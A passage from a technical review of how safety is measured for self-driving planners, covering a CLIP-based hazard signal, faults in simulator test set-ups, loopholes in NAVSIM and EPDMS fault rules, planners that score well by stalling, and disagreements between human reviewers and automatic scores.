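| Hazard within 45° of straight ahead | −0.79 | −1.24 to −0.34 |
| No hazard within 45° | −1.80 | −2.40 to −1.20 |

The interval for near hazards includes zero, so the data don't establish a decrease there. The last row covers only eight episodes, and Tetteh and Fleming did not test whether the rows differ from one another.

The far group may have a simpler explanation. In the September paper, hitting the track wall also counted as contact. "Far" means more than 0.93 distance units away, and cars covered fewer than 6 units in 1,000 steps on average. A car at that speed could not cover 0.93 units in 15 steps, so many of these cars were probably about to hit a wall. The hazard distance may leave out walls, in which case these cars were close to danger even though they were classed as far.

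The tests with rewritten captions avoid this problem because they use the same frames and change only the words. Each row below shows how the similarity to one set of captions changed before contact.

| Captions | Example | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | "the racecar is centered on the track and driving safely" | −0.53 | −0.87 to −0.19 |
| Safe, negated | The racecar is not centred and not driving safely | −0.51 | −0.84 to −0.17 |
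| Dangerous | "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" | −0.23 | −0.55 to +0.10 |
| Nonsense | "the racecar is made of cheese" | −0.36 | −0.73 to 0.00 |
| Unrelated | "a bowl of fruit on a wooden table" | +0.44 | +0.03 to +0.86 |

Negating the safe captions hardly changed the result, which would be surprising if CLIP were judging whether the car was safe. A caption's subject seems to matter more than what the caption says about it. All eight original captions describe a car on a race track. When the car veers off course, a wall or barrier fills the view and the track disappears, so the image matches all eight captions less well. The caption about being off the track and unsafe lost slightly more similarity than the one about being centred on the track. Averaging the similarity to all eight captions, without contrasting safe and dangerous ones, kept 73 percent of the effect.

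The score therefore seems to measure how much the picture resembles a familiar scene. It has some predictive value because an unfamiliar view often precedes a crash. But a score like this might fall when the back of the delivery van fills the camera's view, whether or not a pedestrian is about to step out.

The wording still has some effect. There are 70 ways to divide the eight captions into two groups of four, and the real division into safe and dangerous produced the third-largest fall. A larger version of CLIP gave a more promising result with the same captions: its similarity score for the dangerous captions rose by 0.84 standard deviations before contact. Tetteh and Fleming did not try the rewritten captions on that version, so it may be detecting hazards. *DriveVLM-RL* uses an even larger version with different captions, so the October results can't show what its signal responds to.

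The camera position matters too. In FormulaOne, only the driver's view showed a clear fall before contact. In another task, only the overhead views did, and in a third, three of the four views did. In MetaDrive's top-down view, the researchers found no change at any of 51 time points around 416 contacts. CLIP scored this same view when the bonus seemed to reduce catastrophes in the hard setting.

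### Training with a constant or a replayed score

A *placebo control* is a training run that replaces the hazard signal with one that carries no information about the current scene. If the agent improves as much with the placebo as with the real signal, the improvement probably doesn't come from detecting hazards.

Tetteh and Fleming trained four versions of the agent in MetaDrive's hard setting. The first had no signal, and the second had the real $\kappa$. The third had $\kappa$ fixed at 0.85, its average over 600 earlier drives. The fourth had a recording of $\kappa$ from a different episode, which rose and fell as smoothly as the real one but was unrelated to what the car was facing. They tested every training run on 200 episodes.

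| Confidence weight | Training runs | Catastrophe rate | Share of episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 10 | 0.281 | 0.353 |
| Real score | 10 | 0.192 | 0.239 |
| Constant | 15 | 0.176 | 0.217 |
| Replayed from another episode | 15 | 0.210 | 0.263 |

The constant had the lowest catastrophe rate, 0.106 below the rate with no signal. The researchers had chosen this as their main comparison in advance. If the constant had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 28 (p = 0.036). But the difference is smaller than the experiment's *minimum detectable effect* of 0.133, the smallest true difference it had a good chance of detecting. Significant estimates below that size are often too high, because a true effect that small needs some help from chance to reach significance.

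The real score and the constant differed by 0.016 (p = 0.71), but this doesn't show that they are equal. Given how much the runs varied, a rough 95 percent interval runs from the real score being 7 points better than the constant to 11 points worse. Seven points is most of the 9-point gap between the real score and no signal, so the picture could still be contributing something useful. Showing that the real score and the constant are within 5 points would take roughly 80 runs of each. We can conclude even less about the replayed score, since no comparison with it had a p-value below 0.11.

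The researchers conclude only that the safety gain can arise without a confidence weight that varies with the image. Even that claim has a gap, because the bonus multiplies the weight, $\kappa$, by the similarity to the safe captions, and the paper does not say whether the constant version also held that similarity constant. If not, some visual information still reached the agent through the bonus, though probably very little, since the similarity to the dangerous captions varied by only about 1 percent in FormulaOne.

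With $\kappa$ fixed, the agent earns about 0.05 points at every step almost regardless of what it does. Like the per-step bonuses in some CARLA rewards, this favours long episodes and may have made some cars passive. In the September tests of the hard setting, 29 percent of the episodes with the signal had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5 percent without it. But most of these came from two of the ten training runs, and passivity wouldn't explain why catastrophes rose in the easy setting.

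### Faults in the test software

Tetteh and Fleming also found four faults in their test set-up, which combined MetaDrive with two widely used packages, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe. None of the faults produced an error message.

The most serious problem is that the agent was tested on scenes from its training set. The researchers requested scenes 10,000 to 10,049, intending them to be new, but the software divided each number by the size of the training pool, 10,000, and used the remainder, so it loaded scenes 0 to 49. All versions of the agent had the same advantage, so comparisons between them are still fair, but the catastrophe rates don't measure how the agent performs on unfamiliar roads.

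MetaDrive also generated new traffic every time a scene restarted. Two drives by the same policy in the same scene differed at all 1,000 steps, so agents tested on the same scene had faced different vehicles. In an earlier evaluation, the signal seemed to cut catastrophes in the medium setting from 41 to 26 percent. The gain disappeared with fixed traffic and a fresh simulator for each episode. These fixes may be the reason, but the policies and number of episodes had changed too. Hardware also affected reproducibility. Recorded FormulaOne drives replayed exactly in all five attempts on the original group of machines but in none of seven on others.

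The fourth fault was that the logged return included the caption bonus. In nine FormulaOne runs, the bonus made up 99.1 to 99.8 percent of the logged return. One version had an average logged return of 63.8, of which 63.5 was bonus and 0.33 came from driving. For an agent without the signal, the logged return was 0.74. The first agent therefore looks 86 times better on a training curve, even though it earned less from driving.

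The return was low because these agents drove badly. In 1,000 test episodes of FormulaOne, no policy in the September paper completed any of the track's seven stages, and the policies that moved least tended to have the lowest costs. The choice of baseline could also reverse the result. The agent with the signal had a catastrophe rate of 8.0 percent, compared with 18.3 percent for a baseline with different training settings and 2.5 percent for one with matching settings.

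### A procedure for any learned hazard term

Most of these checks need no captions, so they also work for hazard terms that a team has trained itself. The checks that take the least work come first.

1. Record drives by policies that have never received the term, using the camera view and model version intended for training. Log the true distance and time to collision for everything the car could hit, including walls and kerbs.
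2. Compare the term before contacts and near misses with its value at matched safe moments from the same drives. It should respond more strongly as the hazard gets closer. Compare it with something trivial as well. In FormulaOne, the amount of edge detail in the image showed about 60 percent of the change that the caption margin did, and the data could not rule out that the two were equally good.
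3. Change the hazard and nothing else. In the van scene, this means rendering the same frame with and without a pedestrian at the van's edge, then changing the colour of the van. The term should react to the pedestrian and ignore the paint. If it uses captions, negate them and try some about fruit.
4. Train four versions, with no term, the real term, a constant equal to its average, and a recording from another drive. Freeze every part of the term that depends on the image. Catastrophe rates in MetaDrive's hard setting varied by about 11 points between runs, and with that spread it takes nearly 20 runs of each version to detect a 10-point difference reliably.
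5. Test on scenes that the training software cannot load, and check their contents as well as their numbers. Run one test twice to confirm that the results match. Report the return without the bonus, along with distance travelled and routes completed.

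## How automatic safety scores are computed and what they leave out

Each rule in an automatic safety score simplifies the drive. A designer who knows the rules can work out which kinds of bad driving would still get a perfect score.

### One collision, step by step

Suppose the car creeps out from behind the delivery van until its front is in the oncoming lane, then stops there. An oncoming car hits it 1.5 seconds later.

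NAVSIM's program first checks for contact. It draws a rectangle around every road user, moves the tested car along its planned path for four seconds, and checks ten times a second whether two rectangles overlap. A light scrape counts the same as a crash at full speed. The rectangles come from labels on the recording, and some labels are wrong. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human drivers in the recordings scored 99.4 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, and that low human scores often came from faulty rectangles. Coarse measurement caused similar errors in older tests. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) found that a grid of half-metre squares registered a collision in about 2 percent of recorded human paths, although none of those drivers had hit anything.

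NAVSIM deals with faulty labels by leaving out scenes in which the human driver's PDMS is below 80. But failing the TTC test alone limits PDMS to 58, so the filter removes every scene in which the human failed that test, about 2 percent of the recordings. Some of those failures were also label errors, but the filter removes any real close calls among them too. It also explains why the human drivers compared with *DriveZero* scored exactly 100 on collisions, staying on the road and TTC.

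Next, the program determines who was at fault. NAVSIM's rule comes from nuPlan, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that a planner should lose points only for collisions it could be responsible for. *EPDMS Metrics* documents the version of the score used in Autoware, an open-source driving system. It lists the fault checks in order, and the first one that applies determines the result.

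1. If the tested car is moving at 0.05 m/s or less, it is not at fault.
2. If the other object is stationary, the car is at fault.
3. If the other road user is behind the car, the car is not at fault.
4. If the car's front bumper made contact, the car is at fault.
5. Any other contact is a side collision, and the car is at fault only if it was across more than one lane or off the drivable area. (NAVSIM's own rule also includes side collisions in an intersection.)

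The car in the example keeps its full score because it had stopped. If it had still been rolling at 0.1 m/s when the oncoming car struck its front bumper, the whole scene would have scored zero. The checks depend on the moment of contact and leave out how the car came to be standing in the oncoming lane.

Side collisions have a similar gap. If the car drifts within its own lane and knocks over a cyclist riding alongside, the score does not count the car as at fault. Versions of the score also differ in how they count multiple collisions. In NAVSIM, hitting one traffic cone halves the score and hitting two reduces it to zero. Autoware's version counts only the worst single contact, so a car that hits a whole row of cones keeps half its score.

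The time-to-collision (TTC) test should catch some of the danger that the collision rule misses. At each step, the program extends the car's motion in a straight line and checks for contact within the next 0.9 seconds. Criticality Metrics' *Time To Collision (TTC)*, a reference page on traffic risk measures, lists published thresholds of 1, 1.5 and 3 seconds, so NAVSIM's limit is more lenient than all three. At 50 km/h, a car covers 12.5 metres in 0.9 seconds and needs about 12.1 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s², which leaves almost no time to react. The reference page also rates TTC as less suitable for pedestrians and cyclists.

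The stopped car passes this test too, because the oncoming car was still more than 0.9 seconds away when it stopped. Autoware's version compares the car's projected position with where the other road users went in the recording. If the pedestrian stayed behind the van, they would not cause the car to fail the test, however fast it passed.

### The exemption and the average

EPDMS adds an exemption that gives the planner full marks on any rule where the recorded human driver scored zero in the same scene. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced this so that planners would not lose points for faulty labels or for sensible manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle.

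The exemption is sensible, but it covers any breach of the rule, even one unlike the human's. In Autoware's version, a car gets full marks for driving direction if it covers less than 2 metres of oncoming lane in any one second, half marks for 2 to 6 metres, and zero for 6 metres or more. If the human passed the van at 7 m/s, the human scored zero, so a planner could stay in the oncoming lane for the rest of the scene without losing marks for direction. If the human passed more carefully, at 4 m/s, the human got half marks, which is not low enough for an exemption, so a planner that copied this pass would lose half its score.

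Papers also report EPDMS totals from different versions of the software. *WA-JEPA* (2026) distinguishes an older total from a corrected one, which the software recalculates after applying the exemption. Small differences between papers are hard to interpret without knowing which version each paper used.

Finally, the program averages over scenes. The best recent planners score around 98.5 on collisions. If every failure were a collision with a road user, they would crash in one scene in 67, or about once every four and a half minutes of driving. The scenes are deliberately difficult, so this rate isn't a prediction for the road, but 98.5 sounds much safer than it is. The average also doesn't show whether the failures involved pedestrians or parked cars.

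NAVSIM's second version multiplies the score for a planner's first path by a score for continuing from prepared starting points near where that path ended. Cao and colleagues discarded starting points that already broke a gate rule, such as the rule against driving in the wrong direction. A planner that ends its first path in the oncoming lane may therefore continue from a safer position nearby, and the test would not show whether it could recover from its own error.

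### Traffic that cannot react

Rules for assigning fault matter especially when the other traffic replays a recording. If the tested car slows down where the human driver in the recording did not, the recorded vehicle behind keeps going and hits it.

In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They rebuilt recorded street scenes in 3D and ran four planners in 55 of them. Each episode ran once with replayed traffic and once with vehicles that followed their recorded path and speed until something blocked them, and then braked. They counted a collision as the planner's fault unless its car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. The table gives the number of episodes with each kind of collision, out of 656 pairs.

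| Planner | At fault, replayed | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replayed | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

With replayed traffic, 98 percent of the not-at-fault collisions were rear-end collisions, and only 6 percent followed hard braking by the tested car. Nearly all of the rear-end collisions disappeared once the vehicles behind could brake, so a raw collision count would have been a badly wrong measure of the tested car's safety.

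The at-fault count was much more stable, rising by 4 percentage points with reactive traffic (95 percent interval from −2 to +10). This difference is too uncertain to establish the claim in the paper's abstract that replay under-counts the collisions planners cause. The four planners ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, although adjacent planners were too close to separate.

Li and colleagues did not test whether their reactive traffic behaves like real drivers. Their simulated camera images also get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. Only 64 percent of the at-fault collisions with reactive traffic happened where the images were still reliable enough to attribute the crash to the planner.

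The choice of traffic model can also change which planner scores best. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) tested planners in 1,000 highly interactive scenes with eight kinds of traffic. In traffic that followed simple rules for keeping its distance from the vehicle in front, a planner trained by self-play scored 45.1 out of 100, and SMART, a model that imitates recorded drivers, scored 28.1. When the traffic replayed recorded driving, they scored 37.1 and 38.3. Replay presumably suits SMART because a planner that drives much as the original driver did stays out of the recorded vehicles' way. The self-play planner's highest score, 59.5, came in traffic trained the same way it was.

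In a "closed-loop" test, other road users may not react to the self-driving car. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a current closed-loop challenge in which the planner gets new camera images as it drives, but all other road users replay the recording. NAVSIM's second version has reactive vehicles, but its pedestrians follow their recorded paths.

### Whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

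A planner can produce good four-second paths and still drive badly as its small errors add up. To see how closely path scores match driving scores, researchers test the same planners both ways and calculate the correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none.

Cao and colleagues measured how well other scores correlated with the closed-loop score across 83 planners in nuPlan. The correlation was 0.83 when they scored a single path and 0.89 with the two-stage version. It was almost zero for an older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned and human paths.

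These figures are encouraging, but the comparison was fairly easy. The 83 planners included very crude ones, such as one that keeps the car at a constant speed, and all of them received exact positions instead of camera images. The open-loop and closed-loop scores also share many of their rules. If a shared rule fails to penalise knocking over a cyclist, both scores have the same fault and the correlation stays high. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that making the closed-loop traffic reactive had little effect on the closed-loop score's correlation with PDMS.

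Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, which is a harder test because the two benchmarks use different simulators and rules. PDMS and the Driving Score ranked the eight planners similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but with so few planners a rough 95 percent interval runs from 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from the three weakest planners, which are last in both rankings. Among the other five, the correlation falls to 0.60. Repeating a Bench2Drive test with a different random seed can shift the score by about 5 points, more than the gap between some of the planners. On this evidence, PDMS can separate weak planners from strong ones but is a poor guide for choosing between two strong ones.

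The low correlation of 0.45 for the collision subscore is even less certain, with an interval from about −0.4 to 0.9. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so their scores varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. The Driving Score also depends heavily on finishing the route, so a planner can rank well in both benchmarks without being especially safe.

### High scores and common hazards

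In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested whether two planners with high Bench2Drive scores could handle common hazards. They built 100 new CARLA routes with roadworks, pedestrians crossing unexpectedly, and people hidden behind vehicles or buildings. They used the same scoring program as Bench2Drive and towns the planners had trained in. LEAD's Driving Score fell from 94.70 on Bench2Drive to 39.95 on the new routes, and SimLingo's fell from 85.07 to 41.00.

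| Hazard | Routes | LEAD score | LEAD routes with a collision | SimLingo score | SimLingo routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 75 | 39.1 | 36% | 33.3 | 45% |
| Pedestrian crossing unexpectedly | 10 | 40.6 | 70% | 55.8 | 50% |
| Hidden pedestrian or cyclist | 15 | 43.7 | 60% | 69.7 | 40% |

Some of the fall in scores must come from harder scenes, but the experiment can't show how much because Sahu and colleagues report no reference driver on the new routes, such as a person or a program that knows every position exactly. A reference score of 95 would mean that the planners caused nearly all of the fall, while a score of 60 would mean that much of it came from the routes.

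One scenario shows what automatic safety scores can leave out. A child runs into the road on a stormy night. SimLingo hit the child at 35.9 km/h, 0.65 seconds after the child came into view. At that speed, the car had about 6.5 metres to stop in and would have needed 6.2 even if it had braked instantly at 8 m/s², which is hard to do on a wet road. The collision was almost unavoidable by then, although a careful driver might have approached more slowly. LEAD hit the child at 20.7 km/h, 1.2 seconds after the child came into view. At that speed, it could have stopped in about 4 of the 7 metres available, but it alternated between braking and accelerating.

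Roadworks are better evidence of a real weakness, because cones and barrels do not suddenly move into the road. They also account for much of the fall in SimLingo's score. On the 25 other routes it averaged 64, so its fall there was less than half as large. LEAD averaged only 42 on those routes.

Besides colliding, LEAD got stuck on 33 of the 100 routes and SimLingo on 19, which also lowered their scores.

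Sahu and colleagues also propose a SafeDriving Score, which adds penalties for hitting cones, drifting from the lane and colliding without having braked. LEAD scores 11.85 on it and SimLingo 15.27. The added penalties lower each planner's score by only about 3 points. Most of the drop comes from multiplying the result by a comfort score, which is 0.32 for LEAD and 0.41 for SimLingo. A driver who braked hard to save the child could get a lower comfort score for it.

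### Standing still as a way to score well

A car that hardly moves has few at-fault collisions, so it can get a good safety score by stalling. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) found an example of this in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, while building simulated road users for testing self-driving cars. Their model has adjustable settings for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. They tested the speed setting by turning it towards slower driving and measuring how much a speed penalty fell, counting a larger fall as better control.

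An early version of the model scored about six times as high on this measure as the final one. But 76 percent of its road users had stalled, moving less than 10 centimetres in a time step, though some of these may have been parked cars. Average speed fell to 61 percent of the recorded speed, while the final model kept 95 percent. The final model's lower score therefore reflected better control, since someone who asks for slower traffic usually still wants it to keep moving.

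Lu and colleagues recommend reporting the share of stalled road users and the average speed next to any such score, and they also did this for their safety setting. The setting improved the safety measure while road users kept 97.9 percent of the recorded speed and stalling rose by only 0.9 percentage points, so the improvement probably did not come from road users standing still.

The same check is useful for planners, because a progress term does not always penalise waiting. NAVSIM compares the car's progress with the distance that a rule-based planner could safely cover, and drops the comparison if that distance is under 5 metres. The rule-based planner can't change lanes, so it would probably stop behind the van. A car that also waited there would then lose no points for progress. (The earlier comparison, in which waiting scored 58.3, assumed that the van was passable.)

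### Taking the pedestrian out of the picture

A planner may keep clear of a pedestrian because it responded to them or because it would have stopped short anyway. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by editing the pedestrian out of the camera image and running the planner again. If the path stays the same, the pedestrian had no effect on it.

They tested six planners on real street scenes. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original image and in only 8.5 percent of the edited ones. The effect of the pedestrian is the average distance between the two paths over 2.5 seconds:

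$$F = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \left\lVert X_t - X'_t \right\rVert$$

Here $X_t$ is the planned position at time $t$ with the pedestrian in the image, $X'_t$ is the planned position without the pedestrian, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of times, 0.1 seconds apart. A change counts as avoidance only if $F$ is at least 0.5 metres and the car's clearance from the pedestrian, averaged over the path, increases by at least 0.5 metres. The threshold for $F$ is low, because braking gently at 1 m/s² would move the path by about a metre on average.

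The most informative cases are those that require a response because the path planned without the pedestrian comes within a metre of where the pedestrian actually went. The researchers ran 246 NAVSIM scenes from Singapore at three input speeds (the recorded speed, 4 m/s and 8 m/s) and found 787 such cases across the six planners. Only 15 (1.9 percent) showed avoidance. The median change in clearance was at most 3 centimetres for every planner. Darkening the image to look like night moved the paths more than removing the pedestrian did.

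The EPDMS scores in the table come from NAVSIM's Singapore scenes. The planned distance and collision figures come from a separate set of street scenes in Boston and Singapore, and the collision figures are for an input speed of 8 m/s.

| Planner | Planned distance relative to human | Collisions, pedestrian visible | Collisions, pedestrian removed | EPDMS, all 783 scenes | EPDMS, 246 scenes near a pedestrian |
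|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 7.6% | 9.2% | 53.5 | 77.5 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 9.9% | 10.7% | 50.9 | 77.4 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 6.1% | 65.2 | 37.1 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 32.1% | 29.8% | 68.3 | 41.4 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 66.3 | 78.8 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 40.5% | 36.6% | 35.9 | 61.7 |

Seeing the pedestrian made little difference to any planner's collision rate. DiffusionDrive had a fairly low collision rate, largely because it planned to travel only half as far as the human did. Retraining it to make more progress might remove the only thing keeping it away from pedestrians. AutoVLA had the highest EPDMS across all scenes but ranked fifth in scenes near a pedestrian. The two rankings were essentially uncorrelated (−0.09), though six planners are too few to measure this precisely.

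The results probably understate how well these planners would respond on the road. Each planner produced one path from one moment, so a car that would have braked half a second later got no credit. The researchers also changed the input speed without changing the camera images, which may have confused planners that use several frames. SimLingo had trained only in simulation but was tested on images of real streets, which could explain part of its poor result. But *ReactBench-AD*, which inserted pedestrians instead of removing them, also found that a planner trained by imitation rarely responded. The editing is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the weakness.

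Planners can also fail by reacting to pedestrians who pose no danger. Yang and colleagues therefore removed pedestrians from scenes that required no response and checked whether the planned path stayed the same. Without this check, a planner that swerved for every pedestrian would appear to be responding to danger. SimLingo's paths changed the most in these scenes.

Showing whether a planner responds to danger takes hundreds of images in which a response is necessary. About 50 images were enough to show that four of the six planners planned paths much shorter or longer than a human's, so evaluations can report planned distance alongside every collision rate with little extra work.

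## Where human reviewers and automatic scores disagree

An automatic score can penalise a drive that a reviewer considers acceptable (a *false alarm*) or give full marks to a drive that a reviewer considers dangerous (a *miss*). If the score is also the reward, false alarms discourage acceptable driving and misses fail to discourage dangerous driving.

The choice of drives to review affects which of these errors people find. If they check only the collisions that a program recorded, they can find false alarms but not misses. This is one reason published rates of agreement between people and programs range from 41 percent to more than 99 percent.

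### Collisions that the researchers excused

The review of Gigaflow by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues is the clearest example of false alarms. They blamed their policy for only five of its 187 collisions in Waymax. They also reviewed its 15 collisions in nuPlan's 1,118 scenarios. The table shows the causes they gave, with the Waymax counts calculated from their percentages.

| Cause, according to the researchers | Waymax | nuPlan |
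|---|---|---|
| Another road user overlapped the car from the start, or appeared inside it | 78 | 9 |
| Other vehicles drove badly | 104 | 2 |
| A pedestrian walked into the car | not listed | 4 |
| The policy was at fault and could have avoided it | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 187 | 15 |

The collisions in the first row need little human judgement, because a program can check whether two road users overlap when a scenario begins. Removing these 78 collisions from the Waymax total leaves 109, which lowers the rate from one in 236 scenarios to about one in 400.

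The second row depends much more on the researchers' opinion. Vehicles in Waymax follow the paths of recorded drivers, while a simple model controls their speed. Presumably some of them swerved into the self-driving car because the recorded driver had changed lanes there when the space was empty. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues called these collisions unavoidable. If another reviewer decided that the car could have braked in time in 10 of the 104 cases, the number of at-fault collisions would rise from 5 to 15. The true figure for Waymax is therefore between 5 and 109, and the researchers, who were judging their own system, chose the lowest value in that range.

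They may well be right about most of these cases. Even the five collisions they accepted had other contributing factors, such as perception errors. In one, the policy was trying to avoid a vehicle approaching fast from behind.

The nuPlan pedestrian collisions are harder to classify. The pedestrians could not react to the car, and they walked into it while it was stopped or swerving to avoid them. Most people would excuse the car if it had stopped, but if it was swerving, a reviewer would also want to know how fast it had approached.

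The same question comes up in CARLA, where the researchers attributed most infractions to the benchmark. Gridlock caused by the simulated traffic accounted for 33 percent, pedestrians and cyclists darting into the road for 20 percent, and imprecise checks at stop signs and red lights for 16 percent. They argue that a policy could avoid the darting pedestrians only if its designers tuned it drastically to that scenario. But whether a collision was avoidable depends on how far back the reviewer looks. For example, SimLingo could hardly have stopped for the child in *Safe2Drive*, but it could have approached more slowly.

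Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not report reviewing the 43,910 Waymax scenarios that ended without a collision. If the car passed within a few centimetres of a pedestrian in one of these scenarios, that scenario would not be among the cases they examined. Their review could therefore lower the policy's collision count but not raise it.

### Pairs in which the lower-scoring path looked better

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared EPDMS with a person's choice between two paths. Each pair contained the recorded human driver's path and an alternative from a fixed set, in random order. EPDMS gave the higher score to the path that the person chose in 41.4 percent of 1,166 pairs, less than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

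Song and colleagues had started from an odd result in NAVSIM's test scenes. The recorded drivers, who were trained operators, scored close to 100 on collisions and time to collision but only 87 on both progress and lane keeping. In the low-scoring scenes, the researchers often found good reasons for what the driver had done, such as moving over to pass a stopped vehicle or slowing down out of caution. They then searched for two kinds of pairs in which the rules seemed likely to give the wrong answer.

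In the 663 lane-and-progress pairs, one path keeps to its lane and the other makes at least 20 percentage points more progress but fails the lane-keeping rule. A path fails if the car is more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, which usually happens when it passes a van. The human path fails the rule in some pairs and passes it in others. The reviewer chose the human path in 608 of the pairs (91.7 percent).

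In the other 503 pairs, the human path covers at least 20 points less of the achievable distance, and both paths have perfect marks on everything else. The reviewer chose the human path in 304 of these pairs (60.4 percent). In the other 199, the reviewer preferred the faster path to the one a trained driver had taken, which gives some support to *DriveZero*'s view that the recorded drivers sometimes hesitate for no good reason.

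When two paths differ only in progress, EPDMS always scores the faster one higher, so the rule for selecting these pairs fixed which path EPDMS would favour before anyone labelled them. The person chose the faster path in 199 of the 503 progress-only pairs, so EPDMS agreed with the person in 39.6 percent of them. The overall agreement rate of 41.4 percent implies about 284 agreements in the 663 lane pairs (42.8 percent). The overall rate is evidence that EPDMS handles these situations badly, but it does not measure how often EPDMS is wrong in general. It also does not test the collision score, because no path in the test set collided or left the road.

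The lane pairs show that EPDMS gives lane keeping too much weight relative to progress. Failing lane keeping lowers the score by 12.5 points, while 20 points of progress raise it by only 6.25. A car that leaves its lane to pass a van therefore has to gain 40 points of progress to make up for the penalty. If it gains only 30, EPDMS gives a higher score to the car that stayed in its lane and made less progress.

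Some of this disagreement may come from the version of the score used. Song and colleagues' formula for EPDMS omits the exemption for rules that the human driver broke, and their reported totals for human drivers match that formula. With the exemption, both paths would get full marks for lane keeping whenever the human broke that rule. The human path would then score higher in every such pair because it makes more progress. The exemption would not affect the progress-only pairs or the lane pairs in which the human stayed in lane.

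All the labels came from one person, the paper's main author, who has more than five years of research experience in the field. The author refined a written guideline while labelling, checked the labels against it afterwards, and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. Discarding them makes people's preferences look clearer than they are. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether a second person would agree.

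The closest substitute for a second reviewer was GPT-5, a general-purpose model. Given instructions taken from the guideline, it matched 82 percent of the labels on the progress-only pairs. This suggests the guideline is clear enough to follow, but it is not evidence that other drivers would agree with it.

Song and colleagues also trained a model to make these choices, and it agreed with the labels in 76.0 percent of the test pairs. Always picking the human path would have matched the labels in 78.2 percent, although the model was not told which path was the human one. When the researchers swapped the order of the two paths, the model changed its choice in 18 percent of pairs. A team that wanted to replace human reviewers with this model would have to check it as carefully as EPDMS.

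### Near-complete agreement on a narrower question

In *PlanContext* (November 2026), Li, Gao and colleagues found that people and a program agreed almost every time. Their benchmark keeps the camera images and the car's recent motion fixed and changes only the navigation command, for example from "straight" to "left". If the car can reach the left turn within two seconds, the planner should take it. If the turn is 4.5 to 8 seconds away, the planner should carry on for now, and if there is no left turn, it should ignore the command. The program checks whether the planner made the right choice, stayed on the permitted part of the road and obeyed NAVSIM's safety rules.

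Three reviewers with backgrounds in autonomous driving inspected a random sample of 500 cases, each with results from 23 planners, for a total of 11,500 results. They first worked separately, without seeing the program's results, and then discussed the cases until they reached a consensus. The consensus differed from the program on roughly 80 results, or about 0.7 percent. The reviewers also found that 3 of the 500 cases were in the wrong category. Those three cases account for 69 results, so they could explain most of the disagreements.

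This design is much stronger than labels from a single author, but several features of the benchmark made agreement easier. Most importantly, Li and colleagues had removed the doubtful cases beforehand. They kept 9,561 of 12,840 candidates. For instance, they left out cases where a turn was between 2 and 4.5 seconds away, because it was unclear whether the planner should already be turning. Reviewers would probably have disagreed most about cases like these.

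The question was also fairly concrete. People can usually see whether a path turns left, whereas judging whether a driver was too cautious requires weighing trade-offs.

Lopsided outcomes also made agreement easier in some categories, but they can't explain all of it. In the lane-change category, which contains 28 percent of the cases, planners succeeded 0.45 percent of the time, so a reviewer who failed every path without looking would have agreed with the program almost perfectly. Across all categories, someone who knew only each case's category and always guessed its more common outcome would have matched the program about 81 percent of the time, far below the observed 99.3 percent.

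The 0.7 percent figure measures disagreement between the program and the consensus the reviewers reached through discussion. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but it can also hide real differences of opinion. The figure doesn't show how often a single reviewer would have disagreed with the program or with the other two reviewers.

The reviewers also found a problem with the commands themselves, which the agreement rate does not reflect. NAVSIM labels a command "left" or "right" if the route 20 metres ahead is more than 2 metres to that side. The same label can therefore mean a turn, a lane change or a sharp bend, and the reviewers found that only some lane changes had such a label. Li and colleagues think this may partly explain why planners almost never changed lanes on command. The program correctly marked the planners as having failed, but they had learned from ambiguous commands.

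High agreement on one score is also a poor guide to another. On PlanContext's scenes, planners with a higher PDMS tended to score lower on following route commands (rank correlation −0.54). CLOVER had a PDMS of 94.5 on NAVSIM's full test set, one of the highest, but succeeded in only 0.6 percent of cases where it should have taken a new route immediately.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

The clearest evidence of misses comes from public roads. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. In Austin, Texas, they had none in 21 million miles, compared with the three or four expected at the human rate.

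During the same period, people were recording Waymo cars driving past school buses that had stopped for children. In one incident, in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, along with a second arm at the front that keeps children from crossing too close. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a document from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation. Its form lists one incident, no crashes and no injuries.

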